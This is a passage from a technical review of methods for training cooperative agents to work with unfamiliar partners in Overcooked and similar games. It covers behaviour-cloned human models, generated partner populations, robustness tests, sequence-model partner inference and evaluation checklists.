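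A cook that planned its moves was more sensitive to errors in its model of its partner than one that learned them. The planner did well when it had the stand-in's exact policy, but when it used the other clone as its model, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. The cook that learned its moves may have coped better partly because its training partner acted randomly enough to expose it to many different states. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they couldn't rule it out.

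Training with a bad enough clone can be worse than using no human data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) fitted clones to 20 games played by a simulated person, each in a different kitchen. Like real players, this person waited on more than half of the steps. A clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup, although its prediction loss was about the same as that of the other clones, mostly because it gave waiting too high a probability. The cook trained with this clone worked less well with the simulated person than a cook trained by self-play. Reinforcement learning can make such a clone's errors more harmful, because it trains the cook to reach states where exploiting those errors increases its reward.

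The remedy was to start the clone from the weights of a self-play agent that could already cook, then fit it to the recordings. These clones did deliver soup, and the agents trained with them scored highest in almost all of the test kitchens. The clones' prediction loss was no better, however, so a low loss on recordings doesn't make a clone a good training partner. A more revealing check is to have the clone play with a copy of itself and compare the score with people's, though Yang and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the recordings would also pass.

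### Tests for odd partners and odd situations

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for rare cases. Each test sets up a situation in Overcooked with one obviously correct response, and the score is the proportion of 50 runs in which the agent gives that response in time. In one test, the partner has stopped moving, perhaps because they have left the keyboard, and the agent has to take over their jobs. In another, the partner is blocking the onion dispenser, and the agent should use an onion from the counter.

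None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written agent that plans ahead and reasons about its partner scored 86% on unusual states and 95% on unusual partners. It scored 75% on the tests meant to require memory, although it has almost no memory, so those tests don't measure memory alone.

The test results often differed from the usual measure, the average reward with a set of held-out partners. For example, starting training games from situations in the human recordings instead of the normal opening raised the test scores, but the average reward stayed the same or fell.

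More variety in training didn't always help. Training with 20 clones gave better results on both measures than training with one, but training with a varied population of hand-written cooks made no difference or made results worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that this population was too diverse for the agent to learn from. Their best results came from training with a mixture of ten clones and ten hand-written cooks.

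### Generating partners from an embedding

Researchers can use z to invent partners instead of recognising them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train an encoder and decoder on recorded games by variational reconstruction. For each training game, they then draw a new z at random, rather than using a recording's own vector, and the decoder plays as the partner this z describes. The Boltzmann policy distribution also turns random numbers into partners, but it learns from the reward rather than from recordings.

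At the fork, a value of z between those of the left-goers and the right-goers might produce a walker who turns left 60% of the time, even if no recorded walker did so. An agent that trains with many such mixtures may be less likely to treat every new partner as one of two types. But mixing these walkers is unlikely to produce a different kind of partner, such as a caretaker who shuts doors.

To produce partners more like people, Liang and colleagues fine-tune both networks on a few dozen human games, then draw z from a normal distribution centred on the average of those games' vectors. This lets them combine a lot of simulated play with a little human play.

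Eighty people played 60-second games with nine agents in two kitchens. In the harder kitchen, players can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. An agent trained directly with a varied population of simulated cooks scored 64 there, while one trained with partners generated from the same population scored 88. With the human games added, the method gave the best results in both kitchens, 60% and 43% above the strongest competitor.

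The trial also contradicted earlier reports that training with simulated populations works better than training with human data. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained by the older method, with a single behaviour-cloned model of a human player, outscored all three agents trained directly with simulated populations. Replacing the clone with a generator trained only on human games improved the score in one kitchen but not the other.

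The generator could not add a strategy missing from its training population. One simulated population contained no cooks who used tomatoes, so the generator trained on it never produced one, and the resulting agent did badly with people in the harder kitchen. Liang and colleagues also show that their generated partners cover more of a two-dimensional t-SNE map than the original ones, but the scores with people are much better evidence.

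This trial supports training with varied partners, but it doesn't show that a policy benefits from receiving z, because the agents never received one. Liang and colleagues leave that question mainly to future work.

### Partners who change or adapt

A long record can keep an agent from noticing that its partner has changed, as with the walker who switched sides after ten left turns. Suppose a woman has gone to the archive on 20 mornings in a row, then changes jobs and goes to the kitchen every day. If z is the proportion of all recorded mornings on which she went to the archive, it stays above 43% long enough that the helper opens the door needlessly on the next 27 mornings and loses 81 in total. If z covers only the last ten mornings, the helper makes this mistake six times and loses 18.

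Forgetting old observations can also cause mistakes. If another visitor has a 60% chance of going to the archive each morning, the helper should always open the door. But a helper that remembers only the last ten mornings will wrongly leave it shut about one time in six, because she happens to have gone four times or fewer in that period. The best length of record depends on how often people change their behaviour, which the helper has to learn from the training data.

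An average over a whole episode can hide this failure. To see it clearly, we can switch the partner at a known moment, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did, and plot the prediction loss and the return from then on. We can then measure how far the return drops and how long it takes to recover.

People also adapt to the agent. In one kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play cook always carried soup along the same path, even when somebody was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The researchers suggest that this is why the cook did less badly with people than with the cloned stand-in, which couldn't learn. A test with a fixed clone can therefore exaggerate the difference between a rigid agent and a flexible one.

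A good model can also become obsolete when people adapt to the helper. Suppose visitors discover that the helper opens the door, and start waiting beside it instead of walking round. The encoder was trained on recordings made when nobody opened doors for visitors, so it has no examples of waiting. It may classify the waiting visitors as not going to the archive, and the helper would then leave the door shut for people who expect it to open. The loss on the old recordings would still be low, so to detect the problem, the researchers have to measure the loss on new recordings made with the helper running, and compare people's early and late visits. Carroll and colleagues propose repeatedly collecting games between people and the current agent, then refitting the human model.

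### Embeddings against plain policies

Recent work on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand, allows a more direct test of embeddings. In *JaxAHT*, the fairest comparison so far, embedding methods beat a plain recurrent policy only in Overcooked.

The unfamiliar partners in that comparison included hand-written programs, agents trained by several other methods, and models based on human play in Overcooked and foraging. Each policy trained either with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of training, which varied mainly in skill, or with a population of agents trained to follow different conventions. According to the paper's text, the better embedding method had a substantial advantage in Overcooked with both populations, though a figure caption attributes the benefit to the more varied population.

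*JaxAHT* also compared methods of producing training partners, mostly by training the same plain policy with each method's population. No method was best on every task. A simple population of self-play agents was among the three strongest methods, even though later methods were meant to improve on it. The paper suggests that earlier comparisons may not have given every method the same amount of computation.

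A transformer might be able to learn about its partner from a long history without a separate embedding. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a version of Overcooked where players see only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes and wrong deliveries lose points. Its two main methods learn to predict actions from long records of play. Algorithm Distillation learns from records of an agent improving over many games, in the hope that the transformer will improve in the same way with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from the history.

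The transformers learned from about 150 million recorded steps per kitchen, with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners were hand-written programs of four kinds, some much more independent than others. The average returns were:

| Method | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
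| Offline reinforcement learning with memory | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

These averages partly measure how well the partner can work alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most independent partners earned between 35 and 40 even when the agent acted at random. When paired with the least independent partners in one kitchen, the transformers scored −18.0 and −23.4, while random actions scored 0, presumably because an agent acting at random rarely delivers anything, correct or incorrect.

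The transformers' returns also stayed almost flat over 100 games with the same partner. Longer histories, larger networks and direct access to the partner's actions didn't consistently help. Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer who their partner is. That may well be right, but their main results don't include a plain policy trained by playing with all 80 partners, or one trained specifically for each test partner. We therefore can't tell how much of the failure comes from the transformers and how much from partners with whom no policy could score well.

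*PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a diffusion policy, which takes a summary of recent states as input, starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. During training, the network also predicts the team's future reward and a future state, which encourages it to keep information about where its partners are heading. It doesn't need these predictions after training.

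They trained the agent on recorded games with three populations and tested it with policies from a fourth. The average returns with a pool of eight test policies were:

| Method | Predator–prey | Foraging | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PADiff | 65.7 | 0.117 | 0.71 |
| TAGET (a transformer that predicts goals) | 60.1 | 0.065 | 0.63 |
| CQL (offline reinforcement learning, no partner model) | 59.5 | 0.000 | 0.46 |
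| LIAM | 53.8 | 0.065 | 0.18 |
| ODITS (another embedding method) | 53.1 | 0.000 | 0.06 |

PADiff did best on every task, and removing either prediction made it worse. Much of its reported average gain of 35% over the next best method comes from foraging, where every method scored close to zero. CQL, which has no partner model, beat both embedding methods in predator–prey and Overcooked. But these agents could see the whole state, and LIAM is designed mainly to help agents that can't.

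Chan and colleagues also gave their policy the same input many times and found that it chose several distinct actions. They see this as evidence that it has learned different ways to cooperate, but random variation doesn't show that the policy can choose the one that suits its current partner. A better test would hold the state fixed and change the partner's history.

Embedding methods don't reliably beat a plain policy trained with varied partners. Their best results come from Overcooked, and even there the outcome depends on the method and the kitchen layout.

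### Describing what a partner can do

A learned z is usually meaningful only for the task it came from. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) replaces it with a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether the partner can chop vegetables or carry plates. A partner who can't carry plates in one kitchen probably can't carry them in another.

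After each task, the method samples 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities and, for each list, plans how the pair would have acted if the partner had those abilities. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what the pair did. If 80% of the lists kept so far include chopping, the method estimates an 80% probability that the partner can chop. It treats any ability with a probability above 50% as present, and the agent plans the next task on that basis. The method needs the goal, the reward and a simulator, but no population of training partners.

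In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the agent's estimates of what its partner could do were almost perfect after five tasks. The partner corrected the agent whenever their plans conflicted. At first this happened for about 75% of the agent's actions. After five tasks it happened for under 30% with a partner who had many abilities and under 5% with one who had few. In Overcooked, the agent was still wrong about roughly two of the ten abilities after five tasks. It gave its partner far fewer impossible jobs, but with two of the three types of partner it needed almost as many corrections as before. Many plans in Overcooked are about equally good, and knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict which plan they will choose.

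This problem was worse with people, because their play seldom resembled the single plan the method computed for each list. Tisnikar and colleagues wrote a version that computes up to 50 plans and keeps a list if any of them fits. They tried both versions on 225 recorded games by 15 people, whose abilities the game had restricted in three ways. With the new version, the proportion of wrong abilities fell from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27.

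That is a large improvement on the original method, but it may not be much better than assuming that the player can do everything. Two of the restrictions seem to remove three of the ten abilities each. One removes handling the three vegetables, and the other removes handling the two plates and delivering. Assuming full ability would then give an error of 0.30, hardly worse than 0.29 and 0.27. The researchers also analysed these games after they were played, so nobody has yet worked with an agent that used the estimates.

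### Checks before use

The cheapest checks should come first, since many agents will fail before it is worth asking people to take part.

1. **Hold out whole types of partner.** New copies of a familiar type are too easy a test. The held-out partners should come from a different source, such as hand-written programs if the training partners learned by reinforcement learning, and a separate set should be used for tuning. Some should stand still, act at random or change halfway through. It is important to report the result for each type, because one very capable partner can raise the average for any agent.

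2. **Train the same policy without an embedding.** It should have the same memory, training partners and computation, and as much tuning. An agent that acts at random is also worth including, in case the partner is doing all the work.

3. **Estimate the best possible result.** Where the types have labels, the researchers can train a policy that receives the true one. For a partner of a new type, they can train a policy with that partner alone. Suppose the plain policy earns 60, the one with the embedding 66 and the one that knows the partner 90. The embedding has closed a fifth of the gap. If the last figure were 62, there would be little to gain from modelling the partner at all. The estimate can be too low: in *JaxAHT*, some general agents beat policies trained for one partner. The paper's explanation is that experience with other partners helps, but the specialised policies had also trained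 for only 10 million steps, compared with at least 30 million for the general ones. The highest return that any agent has achieved with the partner is therefore a safer upper bound.

4. **Test with real people if the agent is meant for people.** Each person should play several games with the same agent, so that the researchers can see both sides adapt. The score alone isn't enough, because a patient player can make up for a bad partner by doing most of the work. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked people how well each agent coordinated with them and how frustrating it was.
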